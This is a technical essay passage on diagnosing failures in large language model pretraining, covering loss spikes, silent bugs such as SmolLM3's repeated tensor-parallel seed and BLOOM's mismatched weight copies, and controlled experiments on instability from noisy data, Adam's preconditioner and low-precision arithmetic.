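The 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches in the same order, but the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models shared both their batches and their peak learning rate, but had 226 and 33 spikes respectively. So neither bad data nor the learning rate can be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, because the z-score measures each model against its own noise. The next step is to check whether models with the same batches spiked at the same steps. The logs are public, so any number of outsiders could do this without a GPU.

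The timing of the spikes suggests that the learning rate schedule was another partial cause. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate fell throughout the run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Among the *K2-Horizon* runs, the 0.9B run was the only one with a falling rate, and it had 91% of its spikes in that period, compared with 43% to 67% for the runs that held the rate at its peak. *K2-Horizon* suggests that a constant high learning rate keeps causing spikes, which is plausible, but the 0.9B model also differed in size, batch size and length of training.

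*K2-V2* did find one contributing factor in small proxy runs, which spiked more often when the optimizer's timescale was badly tuned. The timescale is

τ = B / (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. It measures how long an update lasts before weight decay erases it, as a share of the run. The team settled on 0.107, or about a tenth of the run. Proxy runs with different timescales don't depend on each other, so a team can do this kind of prevention in parallel.

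In the last ten steps before a spike, the gradient norm was a weak predictor as well as a late one. For the 375B model in phase 1, a rise of one standard deviation over those steps (on a log scale) multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. But at most about one step in 800 began a spike, so a spike was still very unlikely after such a rise. The Marin run also had large gradients before its spikes, but they were useful only for clipping, which acts immediately and so doesn't need a long warning.

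### Going back far enough

*K2-Horizon* describes a loss spike near step 199,555 of phase 1, from 0.9 to about 18. The run was restarted from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike. So did four later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500.

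A flaky processor is unlikely to fail at the same place five times. If the replay from step 196,000 read the same batches, as a plain restart normally does, then the spike must have depended on the parameters as well as the data. Small rounding differences probably had time to grow over 3,500 steps and put the model on a slightly different path, but 38 steps were too few.

The loss then spiked again near step 200,520, much as in the small-model experiments, where skipping batches only postponed spikes. This led to the forty-odd restarts from a single checkpoint, as the run kept returning to step 200,500. Rolling back to step 200,000 finally got the run past the spike. The team had deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, so that a string of failures would draw an engineer's attention. But most of these restarts repeated a test whose result was already clear. After two failures at the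 same step, a simple rule could have moved the restart back one checkpoint at a time, and it would have reached step 200,000 on the second move.

More clusters would have helped very little here. The team could have tried several checkpoints at once, but the failure came only a few dozen to a few hundred steps after each one, so trying them in turn was nearly as fast.

The final loss curve omits 69% of the phase 1 spikes because they were on branches that the team discarded. There were fewer separate problems than this suggests, since *K2-Horizon* counts a spike again each time a replay repeats it. The forty restarts near step 200,520 may account for a good share of the 184 discarded spikes. In phase 2, rollbacks fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps. By then the team had changed the data, reset the optimizer and warmed the learning rate up again, so it is unclear which change helped, if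 any did.

### How DeepSeek and Kimi explain their spikes

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. A router sends each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek found that spikes consistently occurred alongside outliers, or abnormally large values, in the expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make the outliers worse. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) calls this a vicious cycle, in which outliers and routing reinforce each other.

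One of DeepSeek's two fixes is meant to break that cycle. The router uses slightly older parameters than the rest of the model, so an outlier from the latest update can't immediately change where tokens go. The software switches this on only when it detects a spike. According to Fireworks AI's *what deepseek v4 says about training platforms*, it rolls the run back, changes the routing and later returns to normal training. Training is about 20% slower while the fix is on, so using it for 5% of the run would add about 1% to the total time.

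Since the fix targets a specific mechanism, its success is better evidence about the cause than success after skipping a batch. But the fix always comes with a rollback, and *K2-Horizon* shows that a rollback alone is sometimes enough. Running two branches from one checkpoint, with and without the older routing, would show whether the routing was needed, though each branch would need hardware for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek says it lacks a full theoretical understanding of why its fixes work.

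Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is unrelated to the Abu Dhabi models. Its developers trained it with Muon and explain the failure in terms of attention scores, which measure how strongly one token attends to another. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) says the largest score grows steadily, often almost in a straight line, until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, tracks the largest score in each attention head (one of the units that compute attention in parallel). When that score passes 100, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key weights. For example, if the score reaches 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100, because the score is a product of the two.

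This is a more specific explanation than DeepSeek's, and engineers can watch the scores climb before the loss changes. Large scores aren't always dangerous, though, so a rising score is probably a better warning than a high one. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the scores in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally, and found a maximum of about 4,800, with more than two dozen heads above 100.

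Moonshot's account also suggests that Muon may have made Marin's trouble worse, if that trouble was in the attention scores. Marin tried Muon in June 2025, on a model without QK norm, a month before Kimi K2 came out.

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares remedies in low-precision training experiments, starting each one at the same step after the same alarm. No trial depended on another's result, so they could run in parallel. Marin and DeepSeek could have compared remedies this way with more hardware. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both test runs, which ended with losses of 3.67 and 3.70. A correction applied later in the attention calculation rescued neither, and those runs ended at 6.45 and 8.07.

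Some recent teams have had no spikes to diagnose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models trained with Muon, none of which had a loss spike. The largest has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The models combined gated attention, extra normalization and a new way of balancing the load between experts, so it is hard to say which of these they needed to avoid spikes.

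## Silent bugs: accounts from SmolLM3, GPT-4.5 and other runs

A training run can have a bug even when its loss curve is smooth. After a crash, engineers know the step at which training stopped and usually have an error message. With a silent bug they have neither, and the bug may have been active since the first step. Its only symptom may be a model that is slightly worse than it should be, which nobody can detect without something to compare it with.

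Several methods that worked on loss spikes don't work on silent bugs. Rolling back is useless if the bug was there from the start, because every checkpoint contains its effects. The team can't replay the failing step, because no single step fails. Tests tend to take a long time, because each has to run until a small difference stands out from the noise. Noticing the problem can take even longer. Jiang and colleagues mention that the loss of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed.

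### SmolLM3's first three problems

SmolLM3 is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 GPUs for nearly a month. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes four problems that came up after training began, of which only the last was a silent bug in the full sense.

| Problem | Test | Result | What the test needed first |
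|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput collapsed | Checked disk-latency records | Storage system was the cause | Nothing |
| Throughput still dropped | Ran the job on single machines | Same drops on every machine, so not hardware | Nothing |
| Throughput still dropped | Planned 32,000 steps instead of 3.2 million | Smaller drops | Nothing |
| Throughput still dropped | Swapped the data loader | Drops disappeared | A suspicion from the step-count test |
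| Loss became noisier | Read the new loader's code | Poor shuffling | The new loader |
| Model weaker than expected | Trained small models with and without tensor parallelism | Tensor parallelism did harm | Nothing, once someone suspected it |

Two separate faults caused the drops in throughput (tokens processed per second). The shared storage system was running out of room and evicting parts of the 24-terabyte dataset during training. Moving the data to each machine's own drives fixed that, but the drops continued because the data loader was also building an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The single-machine and step-count tests didn't depend on the storage fix, so the team could have run them on a few machines on the first day.

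The repair caused the noisy loss, so the problem couldn't have appeared earlier. The replacement loader read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The engineers recognized the pattern from a shuffling bug they had seen a few years earlier, and reshuffled the data in about an hour. Without that experience, they might have spent days investigating the learning rate.

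### The repeated random seed

Training then went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, benchmarks showed the model doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same point, even though the new model was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly. The team could tell because it had SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints for comparison.

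The team had already ruled out most of the differences between the two models. Before the launch, it had tested the new attention design, position encoding, document masking and tokenizer, as well as the data mixture, in ablations, which are comparison runs that each change one thing. These runs used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The design changes had all helped or done no harm, so the problem was probably in the training software. The most obvious untested difference there was tensor parallelism, because SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, while SmolLM3's layers had to be split across two.

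To test this, the engineers trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models with SmolLM3's design, data and settings, one with tensor parallelism and one without. The first had a consistently higher loss and lower scores. They then compared the weights from the two runs, read the code and found that both GPUs in each pair had started from the same random seed.

A simplified layer shows why this matters. Split across two GPUs, it computes

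y = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂

where x is the input, f is a simple nonlinear function, and each GPU holds one A and one B. With the same seed, A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂, so the second GPU repeats the work of the first and y is just 2f(xA₁)B₁. The gradients for the two halves are then equal as well, so apart from rounding differences, training never pulls them apart. If all of SmolLM3's split layers behaved like this, the model had only a little over 1.5 billion different weights. That would explain why, as Hugging Face reports, it performed like SmolLM2 and leveled off at similar points.

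The engineers fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number to its seed. When they repeated the comparison, the runs with and without tensor parallelism matched. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new designs, and these ranked in the expected order. They had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, so detection took about two of the three days. Because the fault was in the starting weights, the team restarted training from scratch and discarded two days of work on 384 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours.

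### What the ablations had ruled out

Hugging Face credits the quick diagnosis to the ablations, which is mostly fair. But the 3-billion-parameter ablations had all used tensor parallelism, so both sides of every comparison had the bug. The comparisons therefore couldn't reveal it, and the results looked sensible.

The ablations probably saved hardware and thinking time rather than rounds. Without them, the team could have listed six differences and tested them all in one round by training six pairs of small models at once, with four of the cluster's 48 machines for each model. But the list would have had to include tensor parallelism, which the team says it hadn't thought of testing before. The team came to suspect it by ruling out everything else.

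Comparing the starting weights on the two GPUs would have been a faster test, since it takes seconds and needs no training. A small check could also have caught the tensor-parallel bug in OPT-175B.

Another silent bug affected the data used after the main training to turn SmolLM3 into an assistant. It deleted every system message (the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave). Someone discovered this by chatting with the model. This kind of testing is easy to divide among many people, though they have to know how a correctly trained model would have replied.

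### GPT-4.5 and the least popular suspect

OpenAI had far more people for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In a recorded discussion that April, team members said the model had taken hundreds of people and almost all the company's effort. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes their account of a bug few of them had suspected.

During the GPT-4.5 run, the team had several unsolved problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated. The team voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The fault was in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI developers use. The team had first suspected its own, more complicated code. According to Timewell's summary of GPT-4.5's development, only certain data and code paths triggered the bug, which made the program access the wrong memory.

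That was a reasonable guess, because huge numbers of people use PyTorch's summation and only OpenAI used its own code. But OpenAI used its own code for nearly all the important operations and fell back on PyTorch for unusual cases, so its run used a PyTorch code path that most people never reach.

The bug crashed the run about once every hundred or every thousand steps, which the team described as very easy to dismiss. An engineer found it by reading the code and noticing the unusual path. According to Deciphr AI, the fix resolved all the outstanding bugs.

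A large group can divide this work because one reader doesn't have to wait for another's result. Dividing it also protects against a bad vote. Suppose the team had ten suspects and each took 2.5 days to check. If they had checked them one at a time, starting with the most popular, they would have finished checking the summation after 25 days. Ten people working in parallel would have finished checking it after 2.5 days, wherever it ranked in the vote. This helps only if the faulty function is on the list, and one this ordinary could easily have been left off.

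Confirming the fix takes longer if the crashes are rare. If a crash happens once in a thousand steps on average, an unfixed run has about a 1% chance of going 4,600 steps without one. At 30 seconds per step, that many steps take about a day and a half. Several replays could split the steps between them if each used different data, since the fault depended on the data. The main run would do those steps anyway, so waiting would waste little time.

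### Dividing the work by symptom

When a run has several symptoms, giving each one to a different group is the natural way to divide the work, but it can make a shared cause harder to find.

Suppose three groups are each investigating a different symptom. For each symptom, there is a 1 in 50 chance that some part of the company's own code contains a bug that would produce it. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that PyTorch's summation contains a bug that would produce all three. A group that knows only about its own symptom should favor the company's code by 20 to 1. Someone who knows about all three symptoms should favor the summation by 125 to 1, because the chance of three separate bugs in the company's code is 1 in 125,000 if they are independent. All three groups could reason correctly and still look in the wrong place, because none of them has all the evidence.

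Whether three symptoms are more likely to come from one shared bug or three separate ones depends heavily on how buggy the new code is. If the chance of a bug behind each symptom is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50, three separate bugs are eight times as likely as the shared one. OpenAI's engineers said they would be very unlikely to launch a run without bugs, so they had good reason to expect more than one. SmolLM3 had the opposite case, in which two causes produced a single symptom, drops in throughput. A team that insisted on one cause would have stopped after fixing the storage system, and the drops would have continued.

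It is probably safer to divide the work by suspected cause or by part of the code, and to give everyone the full list of symptoms. A person reading the summation code can then check whether a fault there would explain each symptom. The team can also test each proposed fix against every open problem, as OpenAI did when it shipped the summation fix to see which other problems would go away.

### When training and generation disagree

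In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Teams often use one program, built for speed, to generate the answers and another to compute the updates. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even if neither has a bug. This causes problems because the training program learns from the answers as if its own version of the model had written them.

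For an answer of n tokens, the disagreement is

r = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ)

where p is the training program's probability for each token and q is the generating program's. If each p is 0.1% higher than the matching q, then after 1,000 tokens r is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The training program would consider the answer almost three times as likely as the generating program did. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel, and r is typically within about 3% of 1. So a small consistent error can matter much more than a small random one, and longer answers make it worse.

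*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* traces this instability to bf16. A bf16 number has 8 significant binary digits and an fp16 number has 11, so bf16 rounding is eight times coarser. Using fp16 in both programs nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. Earlier work had tried to fix the problem by correcting the learning algorithm or making the two programs agree more closely.

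Using bf16 was part of the problem here, although the usual advice from the large runs of 2021 and 2022 had been to switch to it from fp16. Engineers can measure the disagreement without any training by giving both programs the same weights and text. They can test every number format in parallel, so a team that suspected rounding could have checked in one round. As with BigScience's initial weights, the hard part was thinking to suspect a default setting.

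### BLOOM's mismatched copies

BLOOM also had a silent bug, even though its loss curve was smooth. Under tensor parallelism, the layer norms are too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU keeps a full copy, and these copies should always be identical. Jiang and colleagues explain that the new optimizer code for bf16 clipped the gradients of these layers only on the first GPU. If the cap was 1 and the gradient norm was 2, the first GPU would use half the gradient while the others would use all of it. The copies drifted a little further apart each time clipping took effect.

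This didn't show in the loss, because each GPU went on using its own copy. The damage would have appeared when someone merged the copies into one file, either to use the finished model or to move the run to a different number of GPUs. The engineers noticed after ten days, while investigating another error. The published figures for the repair vary. In one place the paper gives 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, in another it gives 9 days to merge the weights and limit the damage, and the slides that Jiang and colleagues presented give 4 days.

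To measure the harm, the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the copies after 2,000 steps raised the validation loss by 1.1%, and merging them after 4,000 steps raised it by 3.1%. The longer such a bug goes unnoticed, the harder it is to repair, which isn't true of a crash.

As with SmolLM3's data loader, the bug came in with a repair, in this case the switch to bf16.

### Checking rules at every step

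An engineer could have caught the BLOOM bug with a simple rule: copies of the same weights must match. But few people think of every such rule in advance. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a program that learns such rules from training runs known to work.

TrainCheck first records what a healthy run does, including which functions it calls and how the model and optimizer change. It then proposes rules from a small set of templates, such as that two values should be equal, one operation should happen inside another, or certain functions should run in a certain order. A rule that fails in some cases may still be useful, so TrainCheck looks for a condition that predicts when it holds. In the BLOOM software, two sets of weights matched once for every 38 times they didn't, so an ordinary statistical filter would discard the rule that they should match. TrainCheck found that the rule held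 whenever the software had marked the weights as unsplit, and kept it with that condition.

The researchers reproduced 20 silent errors, six from their earlier collection and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm for spikes, stalled progress or other anomalies together caught only two, both cases where the model had stopped learning entirely. A tool that checked the shapes of inputs and outputs caught one. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck reported the error at the third. It can detect a difference of 0.00000001 in a single number.

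In the time model, this cuts D from ten days to about a minute. It also shortens the search for the cause, because each broken rule points to a place in the code. The report pointed to the exact cause of 10 of the 18 errors and close to the cause of the other eight.

The checks can run in parallel. The software can check that the copies of a weight match without first checking that the optimizer ran, so it can check a hundred rules independently at every step. On realistic training jobs, the researchers measured a slowdown that was usually below 2%, although they tested only on servers with at most eight GPUs. Learning the rules also takes little compute. The healthy runs used to learn them had at most four GPUs and 100 steps, and the rule that caught the BLOOM bug was learned from a run on two GPUs.

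### Bugs the rules would miss

A detection rate of 18 in 20 is probably too optimistic for a new large run. The researchers needed errors with known causes that they could reproduce on small machines, which excludes bugs that appear only at full scale and bugs nobody has explained. The rate also depends on having similar healthy runs to learn from. Of the errors TrainCheck could detect, it caught 91% on average after learning from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings, and 76% after learning from five programs picked at random from tutorials. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, trained a model made of specialized sub-networks, so a bug in that feature was hard to catch. Developers working on a new design will often have few examples for the code they trust least.

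TrainCheck might have caught SmolLM3's bug. One of the 18 errors was similar, in that several data-loading processes shared a random seed and so fetched identical data. But TrainCheck would have needed to learn from a healthy tensor-parallel run. If it had learned from Hugging Face's own software, it would have treated the repeated seed as normal.

TrainCheck would help less with the other two bugs. The GPT-4.5 bug was in a basic PyTorch operation, and TrainCheck monitors only the Python part of the software. It also records a short fingerprint of each array instead of the values, so it can show that two sets of probabilities differ but not by how much. The size of the difference is what matters in reinforcement learning, where the two sets nearly always differ a little.

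Other tools work before training starts. *torchtest2* (2026) describes one such package and an earlier one, The Deep Checker. Among other things, The Deep Checker tests whether the first loss is what it should be. An untrained model should give all tokens about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 its loss should be near ln 50,000, or 10.8. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe TrainVerify, which proves mathematically that a plan for splitting a model across processors is equivalent to the original model. It would probably not have helped with SmolLM3, where the plan was sound but the starting weights were wrong.

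Someone still has to interpret the alarms. In one case, a user moved a training program to several GPUs and the model stopped learning. The user found a setting that made the problem go away but didn't know why it worked. When Jiang and colleagues applied TrainCheck, with rules learned from a single, quite different example, it reported 100 broken rules. Of these, 48 were irrelevant, including 26 about a missing function that the model was never meant to use. Another 33 indicated that the optimizer's main routine never ran, and 18 that its update step did no arithmetic.

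The researchers guessed that the optimizer was holding the wrong parameters, and confirmed this by inspecting it. The multi-GPU software had replaced the model's parameters after the user set up the optimizer, so the optimizer still held the old ones. Many people could have sorted through the 100 reports at the same time, but the guess came from reading several of them together.

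## Controlled experiments on what causes spikes and divergence

Most of the records so far come from teams that needed a finished model, so they usually stopped investigating once a repair worked. Other researchers have caused spikes and divergence on purpose, usually in small models, changing one thing at a time. Their experiments are better evidence about causes than a logbook is, and they show how an investigation goes when a test takes hours on a few GPUs instead of days on a whole cluster.

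### PaLM's replay test

The best-known experiment of this kind used a full-size model, PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google trained in 2022. Its loss spiked about 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training. To get past a spike, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including the ones just before and during the spike, and the spike didn't come back.

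The skipped batches were not enough to cause a spike by themselves. When the engineers fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint, there was no spike. The simplest explanation is that a spike needs both a particular stretch of data and a model whose parameters are in a vulnerable state.

The two tests didn't depend on each other. Each needed only the spike and some saved checkpoints and took a few hundred steps, so a team with two clusters could have run them at the same time. Rolling back a hundred steps isn't always enough, though. The longest rollback in *K2-Horizon* covered 4,217 steps.

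*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, also attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer. When Ling's loss spiked, the training software skipped the update and mixed the batch back into later training at random, so the model processed the batch again after its parameters had changed. Counting how many of these batches caused another spike would amount to repeating PaLM's test at every spike.

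In their experiments on number formats, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary text can trigger a spike. They took a spike in a model with 162 million parameters and looked for the prediction with the highest loss. The text was about the commemoration of a war, and no sensible filter would have removed it from the training data. The model had to complete the word "Commandery" after seeing "Command", but it gave a score of 782 to the unrelated fragment "ible", and its loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7.

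Sometimes the data is at fault. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of a run to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated for the whole input. The same run had 16 regular downward spikes in each phase of training. The developers had sorted their documents by a hash (a number computed from the text), which put duplicates at the same position in each of the phase's 16 data files. Someone who knew the number of files could have worked out most of the diagnosis by counting the spikes, without running any experiments.

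### Making small models fail like large ones

*Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to reproduce the failures of large runs in small models. It covers two problems that earlier teams had met only at large scale. In the first, the attention scores grow until each token attends almost entirely to one other token. If two tokens have scores of 200 and 100, for example, the second gets less than 10⁻⁴³ of the attention. The second problem is drift in the output layer's scores, which also caused the trouble in Marin's cooldown.

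They mainly varied the learning rate, training each model at seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, normally for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. At high rates, small models failed in the same ways as large ones. Without QK norm, the rate at which training broke down fell as the models grew, so a small model at a high rate can stand in for a large model at an ordinary one. The fixes also worked across model sizes. With QK norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3, and z-loss stopped output scores from drifting in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

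To compare repairs, the researchers used a measure they call learning rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss of an untrained model and ℓ* is the lowest final loss across the learning rates. Suppose five of the seven runs end at 3.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3, and the other two diverge and count as 10.4, the untrained loss. Then S is 2.2. If a repair lowers the final losses of those two runs to 3.5 and 3.8, S falls to about 0.27.

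Testing five model sizes at seven learning rates, with and without a repair, takes 70 runs. No run depends on the result of another, so all 70 could start on the same day.

The researchers also predicted a failure before it happened. They recorded the largest attention score at step 2,000 of each run, and every run with a score above 10,000 later diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of models of different sizes and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged. This took two rounds because the prediction depended on the small runs, but reading the score at step 2,000 gave an answer in 2% of the time needed to finish each run.

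A search for other trends revealed a problem that hadn't yet caused a failure. In larger models at high learning rates, typical gradients shrank toward 10⁻⁸, the usual value of ε, the small constant Adam adds to √v in its denominator. When √v equals ε, adding ε doubles the denominator and halves the update. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, however, and not the sudden spikes that most of the logbooks describe.

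### Adding noise to the data

PaLM's test covered a few hundred batches. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested whether bad data throughout a training set can make a run diverge. They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps. No run trained on clean text diverged.

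Noise caused divergence. With 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all of them diverged when 70% were. Noise that used only five different tokens was much more harmful than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, regardless of which five were used. The repeated tokens in Mellum 2's data are an extreme case of noise with few distinct tokens. Adding layers made models far more sensitive to noise, while widening the layers had little effect. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of its 20 runs with only 5% noise.

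These results are compatible with PaLM's. Noise throughout training can gradually push the parameters into a vulnerable state, even if no single batch would destabilize a healthy model.

The repeated seeds also show that one successful restart is weak evidence that a repair worked. Four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the same settings and 15% noise differed only in their seeds, and two of the four diverged. If half of all unrepaired runs survive, a useless repair will appear to work half the time. A team with one cluster will nearly always stop after the first success, so it won't learn whether the repair made the difference.

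Zhang, Garg and colleagues found a way to tell noisy data from a learning rate that is too high by comparing the largest attention scores at step 1,000. When the learning rate was too high, runs diverged only in settings where the score passed about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the scores never reached 4,000. So if a run diverges after its score reaches 2,500, noisy data is the more likely cause, and the team can learn this from a log instead of two more training runs. The thresholds depend on the training schedule (Wortsman and colleagues found one of 10,000 at step 2,000), so a team would have to calibrate them for its own setup.

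QK norm prevented every divergence caused by noise, even at 70% noise. It also prevents divergence caused by high learning rates. That Marin 32B recovered after the team added QK norm is therefore only weak evidence about what had made its attention unstable.

### Adam's slow average

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that the optimizer can cause spikes by itself. Their simplest example has one parameter and no data. The loss is ½λθ², a valley with its lowest point at θ = 0, and λ is its curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. Ordinary gradient descent then gives

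θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

If ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the bottom. If it is 1.5, the parameter overshoots to the other side but ends up half as far away. If it is 2.5, the parameter lands one and a half times as far away, and each jump is longer than the last. Training is stable only if λ is below 2/η. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley.

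Adam divides each step by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients, so the curvature that matters is λ/√v. Adam's momentum raises the limit by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 at the usual β₁ of 0.9. The condition becomes

λ/√v < 38/η

In the one-parameter example, λ is 1, so a spike should start when η/√v reaches 38. The spike started at that value for every learning rate the researchers tried.

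This can happen because training is going well. As the gradients shrink, v shrinks too, and the effective steps get larger until they cross the limit. The gradients then begin to grow, which should raise v and make the steps smaller again. But v follows the rule

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

so it keeps falling for as long as the squared gradient is smaller than v. If the gradient is a hundredth of √v, it has to grow a hundredfold before v rises at all. Even then v responds slowly. With β₂ at 0.999, the gradient has to reach about 55 times √v to halve the effective step in a single update. With β₂ at 0.95, it has to reach only about eight times √v.

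A larger model, with 10 million parameters, had seven spikes, and each came when the curvature along the gradient direction stayed above the limit for three steps in a row. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in a model with 187 million parameters. *COPUS* attributes spikes that occur when a team increases the batch size to the same lag, since the learning rate goes up while v still reflects the old gradients.

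This can't be the whole explanation for large runs. BigScience lowered β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95, and its 104B model still failed. The theory would also be hard to check in a large run, because measuring the curvature takes a lot of compute for models above about 200 million parameters.

The remedies don't always carry over from one model to another either. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 when the spike began, but Wortsman and colleagues found that raising ε to just 10⁻⁶ made their 4.8-billion-parameter model unstable.

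### Rounding errors that appear late

The number format used in training may also cause instability. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained nearly a thousand language models in microscaling formats, which store numbers in 8 bits or fewer and give each small block of numbers a shared scale. Sharp instabilities appeared unpredictably, especially in the larger runs. The researchers then reproduced similar behavior in a simpler proxy model, where they could prevent or delay a divergence by changing the precision partway through training.

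Chen and colleagues used a similar approach to study divergence late in training. They knew that Adam makes the average output score drift. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, since the drift shifts all the scores together, but bf16 rounds large scores coarsely. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only multiples of 4. Scores of 1,001 and 1,000 should give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, but bf16 stores both scores as 1,000, so the tokens get equal probabilities.

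To separate the effect of the drift from that of the rounding, the researchers trained models with 28 million parameters at three levels of precision in the output layer, with five seeds each. The scores grew at all three levels. The runs with the lowest precision diverged first, those with the standard mixture of bf16 and 32-bit numbers diverged later, and those with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable. So growing scores weren't enough to cause divergence without the rounding error. Three fixes that work in different ways, including z-loss, all kept the rounding error small and prevented divergence.

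Sudden spikes in the same kind of model had a different remedy, which was to give the normalization layers adjustable weights. The researchers trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had these weights. All five models without them had spikes, and the other five trained smoothly.

### The flash attention failure, one test at a time

Most of these experiments could run in parallel. The clearest example of a sequential diagnosis involves flash attention, a fast way to compute attention that processes the scores in blocks without storing the full table of scores. For more than two years, people had reported that small GPT-2 models trained with flash attention in bf16 could fail suddenly after several thousand steps. Using standard attention or 32-bit arithmetic avoided the failures, but nobody had explained why they happened.

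In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) found the cause of a failed run. They recorded the order of its batches and reused it in every test, so the data couldn't account for any difference between runs.

| Test | Result | What the test needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Block-by-block calculation turned off | Still failed | Nothing |
| Weights measured in every layer | Layer 2 abnormal | A failed run |
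| Flash attention in layer 2 only | Failed | The layer measurements |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only | Stable | The layer measurements |
| One term of the gradient, δ, computed by another formula | Stable | Nothing |
| Attention's output computed in 32 bits | Stable | The result for δ |
| 32-bit output for six of the 12 attention heads | Stable | The output test and measurements of each head |
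| Only the product of attention weights and values in 32 bits | Stable | The output test |
| 16-bit and 32-bit sums compared term by term | Error jumped where a weight was exactly 1 | A token and a feature picked out by earlier results |
| Weights kept below 1 | Stable | The explanation |

Flash attention first gives the highest-scoring token, or each token tied for the highest score, a provisional weight of exactly 1 and every other token a smaller weight. It then multiplies the weights by the tokens' values and adds up the results. Where the values were mostly negative, the sums tended to round in the same direction. In one example, −4.70399 became −4.71875.

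One such error is negligible, but the errors usually had the same sign, and they fed into δ, which affects the gradient of every attention score. The parts of the model they affected were also similar across tokens and training steps. So the errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction until the loss exploded.

More hardware would have shortened the first half of this search. The model had 12 layers, so 24 runs could have replaced the layer measurements by testing flash attention in each layer alone and in all layers but one. Tests of the main operations in 32 bits could have started in the same round, since anyone who suspected rounding could have listed those operations from the published algorithm. The failure came after roughly 6,600 steps, which should take an hour or two on the four GPUs Qiu and Yao used. Running about 30 such tests at once would have needed 120 GPUs.

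The second half had to be done in order. The researchers had to see that the rounding errors had the same sign before asking why, and they had no reason to look at the weights equal to 1 until they found where the error jumped. But this work needed only calculations on numbers from a single training step, so the waits were short.

Waiting for tests to finish therefore explains very little of the two-year delay. Anyone with four GPUs could have reproduced the failure. More likely, few people with the right skills had a reason to spend weeks on it because it was easy to avoid.

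### A second fault behind the first

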